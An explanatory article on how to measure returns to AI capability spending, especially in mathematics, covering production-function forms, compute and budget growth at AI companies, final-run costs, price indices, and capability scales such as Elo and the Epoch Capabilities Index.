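# Returns to investment in AI capability: is progress in mathematics linear or sublinear in spending, and how can it be measured?

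## What would linear or sublinear returns mean?

Returns to investment in AI capability are the gains in what AI systems can do, relative to the money spent to produce those gains. Spending has grown several-fold a year, while many measures of capability have risen roughly linearly over time. People draw opposite conclusions from these two facts. Much of their disagreement arises because "returns" has no definite meaning until someone specifies an input, an output and a scale.

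### What the money buys

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines a model in its glossary as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks. Most current models learn from data instead of following rules written by hand. During training, an algorithm shows the model examples and repeatedly adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of pieces of text and other material over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems.

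Run time, also called inference, is when the finished model answers questions. Since early 2025, a growing share of the improvement in AI systems has come from post-training and from letting models work longer at run time, writing out intermediate steps before they answer.

Both stages use compute, which researchers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic, or in the money spent on them. By 2025 the largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP. Training is paid for once per model, while run-time compute is paid for again with every problem, which is one reason to count them separately.

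Capability funding is the money spent to make AI systems more capable. It covers training runs, experiments, data and researchers' pay, but not the cost of serving customers. The final training run is only part of this spending. According to Bengio and colleagues, research and development accounts for most of what AI companies spend on compute. Researchers usually measure the resulting capability with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which they score models, often by the percentage the models get right.

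### The forms that returns can take

Economists relate inputs to output with a production function, which Oregon State University's textbook chapter *Firms and Their Production Decisions* defines as the maximum output that specific amounts of each input yield. The simplest case has one input, spending (S), and one output (Q). The letters k, a, c and d stand for constants.

- Linear returns: Q = k × S. Doubling the spending doubles the output.
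- Power law: Q = k × S^a. Doubling the spending multiplies the output by 2^a. An exponent below 1 gives sublinear returns, where a doubling of spending less than doubles the output. An exponent above 1 gives superlinear returns.
- Logarithmic returns: Q = c + d × log₂(S). Every doubling of spending adds the same fixed amount, d.

The table below starts each form at an output of 10 for one unit of spending.

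| Spending | Superlinear, 10 × S^1.5 | Linear, 10 × S | Sublinear power law, 10 × S^0.5 | Logarithmic, 10 + 5 × log₂(S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 28 | 20 | 14 | 15 |
| 4 | 80 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 16 | 640 | 160 | 40 | 30 |
| 256 | 40,960 | 2,560 | 160 | 50 |

Logarithmic returns are a strong form of sublinear returns. Any power law with a positive exponent eventually exceeds them, though this can take a lot more spending. The last two columns are nearly the same up to a fourfold increase in spending, so a researcher with data only from that range could not tell which curve produced the data. At 256 units, the columns differ by a factor of three.

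Elasticity is the percentage change in output when an input rises by one percent, or (dQ/dS) × (S/Q). Linear returns have an elasticity of 1 at every level of spending. A power law has a constant elasticity equal to its exponent, so in the 0.5 column one percent more spending always yields about half a percent more output. Under logarithmic returns, elasticity falls as output grows, from about 0.72 in the table's first row to about 0.14 in its last.

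A chart's axes can make sublinear returns look linear. When spending and output are both on ordinary axes, only linear returns give a straight line. Researchers often put only spending on a logarithmic axis, where each step multiplies the amount by ten, and a straight line then means logarithmic returns. When both axes are logarithmic, every power law is a straight line whose slope is the exponent.

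### Linear in time, linear in spending

Suppose a developer's spending quadruples every year and its best model's score rises 10 points every year.

| Year | Spending ($ million) | Score | Extra spending over the year before ($ million) | Cost of each added point ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 | | |
| 1 | 4 | 30 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 16 | 40 | 12 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 64 | 50 | 48 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 256 | 60 | 192 | 19.2 |

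Progress here is linear in time but logarithmic in spending. Each year spending quadruples and the score rises by 10 points. A quadrupling is two doublings, so each doubling of spending adds 5 points, and the score is 20 + 5 × log₂(S), where S is spending. The cost of an additional point quadruples every year.

If the developer had instead raised its spending by $1 million a year, the same line over time would have meant that each extra million bought 10 points. Exponential progress over time doesn't prove linear returns either. If spending quadruples every year and output follows a power law in spending with an exponent of 0.5, output doubles every year. These returns are sublinear, because linear returns would make output quadruple too.

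Computer chess is a real example. A 2018 post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy plotted the Elo ratings of chess programs from the 1980s onward, which rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years. Elo is the standard measure of playing strength, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64% of the time. Over the same decades, computing power grew by about 60% a year, or more than a millionfold in 30 years, and chess algorithms improved at a similar exponential pace.

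The opposite mistake is to read a jump in output as a jump in returns. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, considered why discoveries of software vulnerabilities had grown so much faster than discoveries in other fields. One possible explanation was that people were spending a great deal of money on using language models to look for vulnerabilities.

The law of diminishing marginal returns applies when one input rises and all the others stay constant, but in AI the other inputs also change from year to year. The largest complication is algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Suppose that in the invented case better methods also halved the compute needed each year. Effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress, would then grow eightfold a year. Those three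 doublings would yield about 3.3 points each, and the extra money alone would account for two of them, or fewer than 7 of the 10 points. Whether to correct for this depends on what counts as spending, because better algorithms come largely from researchers and experiments, which capability funding pays for. An analyst who wants the return to compute alone should remove the gains from better algorithms, while one who wants the return to the whole budget should leave them in.

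An old projection by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, had the same complication. In it, spending a thousand times more on one model, a trillion dollars instead of a billion, raised the pass rate only from about 80% to 90%. Record pass rates were already higher than both figures, because users had found more inventive ways to apply existing models.

Economists use a separate term, returns to scale, for the effect of increasing all inputs together. OpenStax's *Key Terms* defines constant returns to scale as the case in which expanding all inputs in proportion leaves the average cost unchanged. A bigger AI budget comes close to expanding all inputs, since money buys chips, data and staff, but some inputs do not grow with the budget. According to an estimate in Bengio and colleagues, the public internet holds roughly 10^13 tokens (word fragments) of high-quality text,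 and some training sets are already near that size.

### Average and marginal returns

The average return is total output divided by total spending, Q/S. The marginal return is the extra output from a little extra spending, ΔQ/ΔS. In year 4 of the invented case, the developer has 60 points for $256 million, an average of 0.23 points per million dollars. The last $192 million added only 10 points, or 0.05 per million. Someone deciding whether to spend more needs the marginal figure, because the average would overestimate the gain more than fourfold.

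Average returns also require a scale with a true zero. If the test's makers added 100 points to every score, the average return in year 4 would almost triple, but the marginal return would not change. Most capability scores, including Elo, have no natural zero, so only their marginal return has a clear meaning. Elasticity has the same problem as the average return, because it depends on the level of Q.

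Counts of solved problems do have a zero, but the spending behind them is hard to measure. In July 2026 OpenAI gave an unreleased model mathematical problems whose main results had seen no progress for at least a decade, and it solved ten of them for less than $2,000 each. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without getting a solution. If there were 90, the average price of a solution would be $20,000. Including a share of the cost of building the model would raise it further.

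### Diminishing returns and a halt in progress

Under logarithmic returns, the marginal return halves each time spending doubles but never reaches zero, so diminishing returns alone do not stop progress. The rate of progress over time depends on how fast the budget grows. If the developer in the invented case only doubled its spending each year, the score would rise 5 points a year. If it froze spending at $256 million and nothing else improved, the score would stay at 60.

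Bengio and colleagues distinguish a stall from a slowdown in scenarios for 2030 that they prepared with the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation. In one scenario, progress stalls, as the speed of passenger aircraft did around 1960 after thirty years of rapid gains. In another, it slows, as antibiotic discovery did after the 1960s, once researchers had made the easier discoveries. Diminishing returns could lead to either outcome.

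In arguments about AI, "diminishing returns" has another meaning, which causes a good deal of confusion. Late in 2024 TIME described reports that leading companies were seeing diminishing returns from making their systems larger, after Orion, an unreleased OpenAI model, fell short of expectations. The essayist Gwern observed in *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* that people use the phrase to mean results worse than the known scaling laws predict. Scaling laws are the measured relationships between a model's size, data and compute and its performance. They already predict diminishing returns in the economist's sense, so the reports, taken literally, were hardly news. A model can match the predictions exactly and still show sharply diminishing returns in that sense.

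### The disagreement

Some people read the straight lines as evidence of severely diminishing returns. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* that if each equal step in accuracy needs a multiple of the last step's compute, the approach is scaling badly, however good the results look.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepts that returns are sublinear. In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, he writes that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. He still has two replies to the pessimists, though OpenAI raises money on the strength of these arguments and so has an interest in their being right.

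The first is that returns should be measured in the social and economic value of intelligence, not in intelligence itself. Altman holds that this value grows super-exponentially as intelligence rises in equal steps. In the invented case, each doubling of spending buys 5 points, so returns in value are linear if every 5 points double the value of the system. If it takes 10 points to double the value, returns in value follow a power law with an exponent of 0.5. The dispute then depends on how much value grows per point, which no benchmark measures. CSET made a more modest version of the argument, that a small improvement may be enough to unlock a valuable capability.

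The second reply is that costs fall fast. Altman says the cost of using a given level of AI drops about tenfold every 12 months, and cites a fall of about 150 times in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. For anyone content with a fixed level of capability, this more than compensates. It does much less for the return on the most advanced models, because the straight line over time already includes whatever cheaper methods contributed, and adding that again would count it twice. Altman's figure is also a price for using a model, which may move differently from the cost of building a better one.

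### Why mathematics is the usual test case

Mathematical answers can be checked. A benchmark question has one correct number, and a computer can verify a proof line by line if it is written in a formal language. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, by the futurist Ramez Naam, counts formal mathematics, chess and parts of programming among the "highly verifiable" domains, where machines can generate unlimited training data and grade it almost perfectly without waiting on people or the physical world. Jeremy Avigad, who specializes in computer-aided reasoning at Carnegie Mellon University, told Quanta Magazine in *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that the precision of mathematics is part of what attracts companies to it.

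The problems also range widely in difficulty, from school exercises to questions that nobody had solved. Between these are FrontierMath, whose 300 main problems can take expert mathematicians hours or days, according to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026), and the First Proof challenge of February 2026, which gave entrants a week to have their models answer ten research-level questions. The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026), an opinion piece, compares two OpenAI announcements. The first called the company's models good at grade-school mathematics, and the second, three years later, said they had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Few other subjects let a researcher track the same kind of skill across such a wide range of difficulty.

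Easy, reliable checking helps developers train models as much as it helps researchers measure them, so a dollar may well buy more progress in mathematics than in medicine or law. Bengio and colleagues note that most evidence on the methods behind the recent gains comes from mathematics and programming, and that experts disagree about how far those gains will carry over to other fields.

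## What is being spent, and on what?

Any calculation of the return to AI spending depends on what is counted as spending. Possible measures range from the computation used in a single training run to the construction budgets of the largest technology companies, and they grow by a factor of two to five a year, depending on the measure.

### How fast the inputs are growing

Training compute grows fastest. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026, reports that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six times. At that rate, it doubles every 5.2 months. In 2024, Epoch AI recommended four to five times a year as the long-run figure, having earlier found about four times a year for 2010 to 2022.

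Epoch AI estimates that about 40% of the growth came from using more chips, and much of the rest from faster chips and longer runs. Run length has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Epoch AI expects runs to stop lengthening around 2027, when they reach about nine months, because there are economic reasons not to train a model for longer. Developers will then need more or faster chips to keep up the same pace of growth.

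Spending on training runs has grown more slowly than the number of operations they use. Epoch AI estimated the hardware and energy cost of the final training run for 45 frontier models (those among the ten largest by training compute at release) and found that it grew by a factor of 2.4 a year between 2016 and 2024.

Company-wide compute spending has risen faster than the cost of single runs. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Josh You estimates in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* that Anthropic's compute spending grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. OpenAI has committed to spend roughly $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

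The supply of chips grows even more slowly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips that manufacturers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If this trend and the fivefold one both continued, the largest training run's share of the world's new computing power would double every year, which can't go on for long.

Anthropic's staff grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, as Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. That means it multiplied by about 2.5 each year. The company had about 5,300 employees by the end of the period, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of Anthropic's filing to go public.

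Articles on "AI investment" often mean the capital spending of the big technology companies. Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft spent $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI*. This figure is too broad for calculating returns to AI capability, because the spending also pays for data centres that serve customers, and Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute doesn't go to frontier developers. Adding it to the developers' own budgets would also count some chips twice, since Anthropic rents capacity from Amazon and Google.

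### Where the money goes

Company totals include the cost of serving customers, which isn't capability funding, but Anthropic's filing allows a rough separation. In the first half of 2026 the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, estimates that free access took at most $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use.

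That is about two thirds of the total, up from about half the year before. Over those twelve months, Anthropic's total compute spending grew by a factor of 3.8 and the research part by a factor of about 4.9, so excluding the compute used to serve customers changes the growth rate as well as the level.

The line between spending on training and spending on serving customers is somewhat arbitrary, because the same chips do both. Anthropic treats its compute as one shared resource and doesn't disclose how it allocates the cost. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, reported that most chips in a large Amazon data centre answered customers' requests, while Anthropic ran training on some of them in the evening and paused it during the day. An accountant could assign training a share of the cost based on the hours it used, or could treat it as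 nearly free because Anthropic needed the chips for daytime demand anyway.

OpenAI's audited accounts, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained, give a second company's breakdown. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 (Zitron, 2026, *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*). Research and development took $19.18 billion, or 56%, up from $7.81 billion in 2024 (Jacobs, *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*). Cost of revenue, probably largely the cost of running models for customers, was $7.5 billion, and sales and marketing took $5.73 billion.

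Salaries are harder to isolate. Epoch AI broke down the operating costs of three developers, using press reports for Anthropic and stock-market filings for MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies.

| Share of operating costs | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
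| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | not separated | 27% | 15% |

Research compute is the largest item at all three. The staff row covers everyone on the payroll, including salespeople, so researchers' pay is a smaller share than that row shows. Training data has no separate row. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls the division of research budgets among people, data, experiments and run-time compute one of the biggest unknowns in the field.

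Run-time compute became a substantial research expense only recently. Anthropic's staff use the company's model, Claude, to write code, run experiments and process training data. Valued at the prices customers pay, this use first exceeded monthly personnel costs (excluding stock-based pay) in April 2026, and it grew more than 250-fold between January and September. That is about one doubling a month, similar to the pace Epoch AI found in OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that by August, Anthropic had over 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time.

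List prices overstate what internal use costs Anthropic. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company keeps about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve the model. If internal use is as cheap to serve, it costs nearer 15% of list price. Even so, an input series that tracked only training runs and salaries would omit one of the fastest-growing parts of research effort.

### Final training runs are a small part of research compute

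The price people usually quote for building a model is the cost of the final training run, which produces the model that a company releases. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of released models such as GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the exercise for MiniMax and Z.ai. Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, against 9.6% at OpenAI. The total budgets were $141 million at MiniMax, $216 million at Z.ai and $5 billion at OpenAI. The rest of each budget went on experiments at various scales, synthetic data generation, and models that the companies never released.

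The numerator and denominator of each share are both estimates. OpenAI's total comes from documents that investors saw in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter. They listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion for research compute. If it had assumed three, the total would have been $6 billion and the final-run share 8%.

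For the cost of a final run, Denain and Wu start from the number of operations and use this formula:

Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a real training run achieves. At 25% utilisation, a chip with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second performs about 8.9 × 10^17 operations an hour. A run of 10^25 FLOP on such chips therefore needs about 11 million chip-hours, which cost about $22 million at $2 an hour. Denain and Wu consider utilisation between 15% and 35% plausible for pre-training, and prices between $1.50 and $3 an hour. The same run could therefore cost from $12 million to $56 million, even if the number of operations were known exactly. Denain and Wu drew 50,000 random combinations of the uncertain quantities to see how far the errors spread.

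Epoch AI estimated the cost of GPT-4.5 from the hardware, because it knew more about the data centre than about the number of operations. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour per chip. Multiplying all the low values gives about $130 million and multiplying all the high ones gives $1.2 billion, though the values are unlikely to all be at the same extreme.

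One model can also change a company's figure substantially. Hailuo 02, MiniMax's video generator, made up about 40% of the company's estimated final-run spending, and it could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's final-run share falls to 12.2%. Denain and Wu point out that this is too low because they could not remove the research behind Hailuo from the total.

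Later disclosures partly check these estimates. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, and the filing gave $7.3 billion. For OpenAI, Epoch AI used a projection of about $9 billion for research compute in 2025, but the audited accounts show $10.59 billion of research spending going to Microsoft alone. These errors are small next to growth of three or four times a year. Nobody outside the companies can similarly check how they divide research compute between experiments and final runs, though it is fairly safe to conclude that final runs take a minority. If OpenAI's final runs had cost twice the estimate, they would still have taken less than a fifth of its research compute.

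These are shares of spending. Final runs take a larger share of the computation, because a dollar spent on experiments tends to buy fewer operations. During experiments, chips sit idle while researchers fix bugs or wait for the next job.

### The same gain, divided by different inputs

GPT-5's final training run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI's research compute spending was rising from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion a year. Counting only the final run would therefore suggest that OpenAI got a better model with less compute, and would leave out the increase in research spending.

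The choice of input changes the estimated return even when every input is growing. Epoch AI fits a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from results on many benchmarks. The highest score has risen by 14 points a year since developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. If returns are logarithmic, each doubling of an input adds a fixed number of points. Training compute grows fivefold a year, or 2.3 doublings, which gives about 6 points per doubling. The dollar cost of a final run has grown 2.4 times a year, or 1.26 doublings, which gives about 11.

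| Input | Growth per year | Doublings per year | ECI points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, in operations | 5× | 2.3 | 6.0 |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4× | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3× | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| Cost of a final training run | 2.4× | 1.3 | 11.1 |

These figures are illustrations more than measurements. The 2.4-fold figure ends in 2024, when reasoning models were just arriving, and none of the rows removes the contribution of better algorithms. But the return nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom one, even though what the models can do is the same in every row.

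If an output grows exponentially, its returns can be sublinear when spending is measured in operations and superlinear when it is measured in dollars. For an output that triples every year, the power-law exponent against operations, which grow fivefold a year, is log 3 ÷ log 5, or 0.68. Against dollars, which grow 2.4-fold a year, it is log 3 ÷ log 2.4, or 1.25.

Another choice is whether to count only this year's spending or all spending to date. The invented developer whose spending quadruples each year spends $256 million in year 4, which brings its accumulated spending to $341 million. While the quadrupling continues, the two measures grow at almost the same rate. If the developer then froze its budget at $256 million, its annual spending wouldn't grow at all, but its accumulated spending would rise by 75% in the next year. Any progress that year would therefore be compared with no growth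 in spending under the first measure and 75% growth under the second.

Economists usually prefer the accumulated stock for anything durable, such as chips. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, built one for American computing. They multiplied each year's investment by the computing power that a dollar bought, added the years together and subtracted depreciation. Then they related AI progress to this stock (K) and the number of people in computer-science occupations (L):

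Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

Y is output, such as papers, patents or benchmark performance, and A is everything else that affects productivity. The exponents come from the share of research organisations' output that goes on payroll. With the workforce fixed, doubling the computing stock raises output by only about 15%. This fits the long record fairly well, since computing power doubled about every two years while papers and patents doubled about every ten.

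Benchmark performance, however, doubled every two and a half to three years. One explanation Douglas and Verstyuk offer is that they measured the wrong input. They assumed that AI used a constant share of all computing, but the chip designer Nvidia's revenue rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. When they instead assumed that the stock of AI computing grew faster, in line with the compute other researchers had measured for individual models, the formula fitted the benchmarks better.

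### Why dollars need a price index

Costs grew 2.4 times a year while compute grew four to five times a year, which implies that the price of an operation fell by roughly 40 to 50% a year. Epoch AI adjusted its costs for general inflation, but that adjustment follows the prices of ordinary goods, which, like salaries, do not fall that fast.

A research budget therefore needs its own price index, which weights the price change for each kind of spending by its share of the budget. Suppose a developer spends $75 million on compute and $25 million on staff, and a year later doubles both. If the price of compute has halved and wages have risen by 5%, the developer now has four times the compute but only 1.9 times the staff. Weighting these by their budget shares gives 4^0.75 × 1.9^0.25, so the research input has grown by a factor of about 3.3, although spending only doubled. An analyst who ignored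 prices would greatly overstate the return, and one who treated the whole budget as compute would understate it.

The weights rest on the assumption that developers can substitute chips for researchers quite easily. If instead each new experiment needs a person to design it, the effective input is closer to the 1.9. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as an open question, and list shortages of researchers and of experimental compute as possible bottlenecks. Agents make the two categories even harder to separate, since an agent that writes code does a researcher's work at a price that falls as chip prices do.

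Compute prices can also rise. When demand exceeded its capacity in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute at a much higher price than it pays under its long-term contracts, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. In such periods, spending grows faster than the amount of compute it buys.

Counting operations avoids the price problem, and Douglas and Verstyuk argue that physical units are the more defensible measure of computing capital. But chips with the same raw computing capacity can differ in how much AI work they can do. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, because running agents also depends on memory and on the links between chips.

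### No separate figure for mathematics

None of these breakdowns has a line for mathematics, because companies sort research spending by type of cost, not by subject, and the outside estimates use the same categories. Spending on mathematics would include the pay of specialised teams, problems commissioned from mathematicians, training data, compute for training on mathematical tasks, and work on formal proof systems.

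Spending on mathematics is hard to measure partly because much of the cost is shared. A pre-training run makes a model better at mathematics, law and programming, and there is no single correct way to divide its cost among them. A company could publish the costs specific to mathematics, but the total would still depend on how it divided the shared costs.

Without such a figure, nobody can calculate a return to spending on mathematics. The usual substitute is to divide progress in mathematics by the growth of the whole research budget. This gives the right return per doubling only if mathematics takes a constant share of the budget, so that spending on it grows at the same rate as the total. Suppose a mathematics score rises 12 points in a year when the total budget quadruples, an apparent return of 6 points per doubling. If mathematics went from 2% of the budget to 8%, spending on it rose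 sixteenfold, which is four doublings, and the true return was 3 points per doubling. If its share instead halved, spending on it only doubled and the true return was 12 points.

The same gap affects comparisons between subjects. A model may improve faster in mathematics than in biology because mathematics is easier to improve in or because the developer spent more on it, and test scores alone can't separate the two explanations.

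## How does the choice of scale change the answer?

Measuring returns takes a scale for capability as well as a record of spending, and a ranking of models from worst to best isn't enough. Suppose three models cost $1 million, $2 million and $4 million to develop. If they score 1, 2 and 3, each doubling of spending adds one point and returns are logarithmic. If they score 1, 2 and 4, returns are linear. Both sets of scores put the models in the same order, so we can't tell from the order alone whether returns are logarithmic or linear.

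A claim about returns therefore needs an interval scale, on which equal steps stand for equal amounts. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale because going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 30. Finishing places in a race don't, because the runner in second place may be a second or a minute behind the winner.

### Percent correct

The simplest scale is the percentage of a benchmark's tasks that a model gets right, but it is a poor measure of progress near either end. Understanding AI illustrates this with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, when random guessing would earn 25%. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't get much above 93% without cheating. Scores rose little after 2023 because they were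 already near this ceiling, not because progress had nearly stopped.

Even away from the ends of the scale, equal gains in percentage points can mean different reductions in errors. A model that goes from 50% to 60% makes a fifth fewer mistakes, while one that goes from 85% to 95% makes two thirds fewer. The number of points a model gains when it improves also depends on how many questions of each difficulty the test happens to include.

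### Elo-type ratings

Elo ratings come from contests between pairs. The gap between two ratings gives the chance that A beats B:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

R_A and R_B are the two players' ratings. The method works for anything that people can compare in pairs, so some leaderboards rate chatbots by asking users which of two answers they prefer.

An extra 100 Elo points multiply a player's odds of winning by about 1.8 at any level. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) explain in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that Elo is the logarithm of another quantity, Bradley-Terry strength, which works like a number of lottery tickets. A player with three tickets beats a player with one three times out of four. Doubling a player's strength doubles its odds against every opponent and adds about 120 Elo points.

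The same results can therefore show different returns on different scales. If every doubling of compute adds 60 Elo points, returns are logarithmic in Elo, but strength follows a power law in compute with an exponent of 0.5. If every doubling adds 120 points, strength grows in proportion to compute, so returns in strength are linear. The Elo ratings of chess programs rose in a straight line for more than 30 years, which means their strength grew exponentially. Researchers who trained systems of different sizes on the board games Hex, Pentago and Connect Four also found that strength followed a power law in training compute.

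The odds of winning are a good measure of progress in games but a poor one in other work. A model that beats its rival in 999 of 1,000 coding contests is not a thousand times better at programming in any way that matters to an employer. Even in games, better odds can stop being useful. A cheap phone can now beat the world chess champion, so a stronger program gains almost nothing against human opponents.

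### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI tries to get round the narrow range of any single benchmark by joining many of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. It borrows from item response theory, which educational researchers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. One formula predicts the score of model m on benchmark b:

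score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

- C_m is the model's capability, the number that Epoch AI publishes as its index score.
- D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.
- α_b is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores change around that point.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)). It is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1.

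Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The two benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

| Index score | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. At 14 points a year, the best models would take about two and a half years to make that gain on WeirdML and eleven months on ARC-AGI. The same models would therefore appear to improve at very different rates depending on the benchmark.

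Models tested on more than one benchmark provide the links between benchmarks. Suppose model A scores 50% on an old benchmark and model B scores 90% on it. B also scores 31% on a newer benchmark, and model C scores 73% on the newer one. If both slopes are 0.1, the formula puts B 22 points above the old benchmark's difficulty and 8 points below the new one's, so the new benchmark is 30 points harder. A's capability equals the old benchmark's difficulty, and C's is 10 points above the new one's. C is therefore 40 points more capable than A, although they were never tested on the same benchmark.

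Nobody knows the slopes in advance, so a program estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which is less than a fifth of the possible pairings. They chose the values that minimised the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. The fit explained on average 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. Because it gives each model a single capability number, it can't represent specialisation. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. By late 2026 the fit covered 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

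Benchmark scores alone do not determine the scale's zero or the size of its unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues set both the zero and the unit by giving one old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the published index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them. Epoch AI intends a 10-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but because the zero is arbitrary, it is not useful to say that a score of 165 is 10% higher than a score of 150.

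On 4 November 2026 Epoch AI began estimating the index with a Bayesian model. Previously, it found one best fit, then refitted on 500 random resamples of the data to see how much the estimates changed. The Bayesian model starts from wide ranges of possible values and produces a probability distribution for every capability, difficulty and slope. It treats each benchmark score as a noisy draw around the formula's prediction. Each benchmark has its own level of noise, which shrinks as the prediction nears 0% or 100%. Epoch AI publishes the mean of each AI model's distribution and a 90% interval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because they define the units, and every other interval describes an AI model's position relative to those two.

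The fit includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near the ends measure capability imprecisely. *A benchmark is a sensor* gives a rough estimate of this imprecision, using a simplified version of the index. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath would place a model at 161.6 ± 0.75 points, while a score of 95% would place it at 176 ± 4. The Bayesian model handles such uncertainty better than its predecessor, but it uses the same S-shaped formula, so it adds no new reason to think that the steps on the scale are equal.

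### The trend in the index

Epoch AI fits one straight line to the 13 reasoning models that held the top score at release, starting with o1-mini in September 2024, and this line rises 14 points a year. A second line, fitted to ten record-holding non-reasoning models from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, rises 6 points a year. The data are from 1 September 2026, before the change to the Bayesian method.

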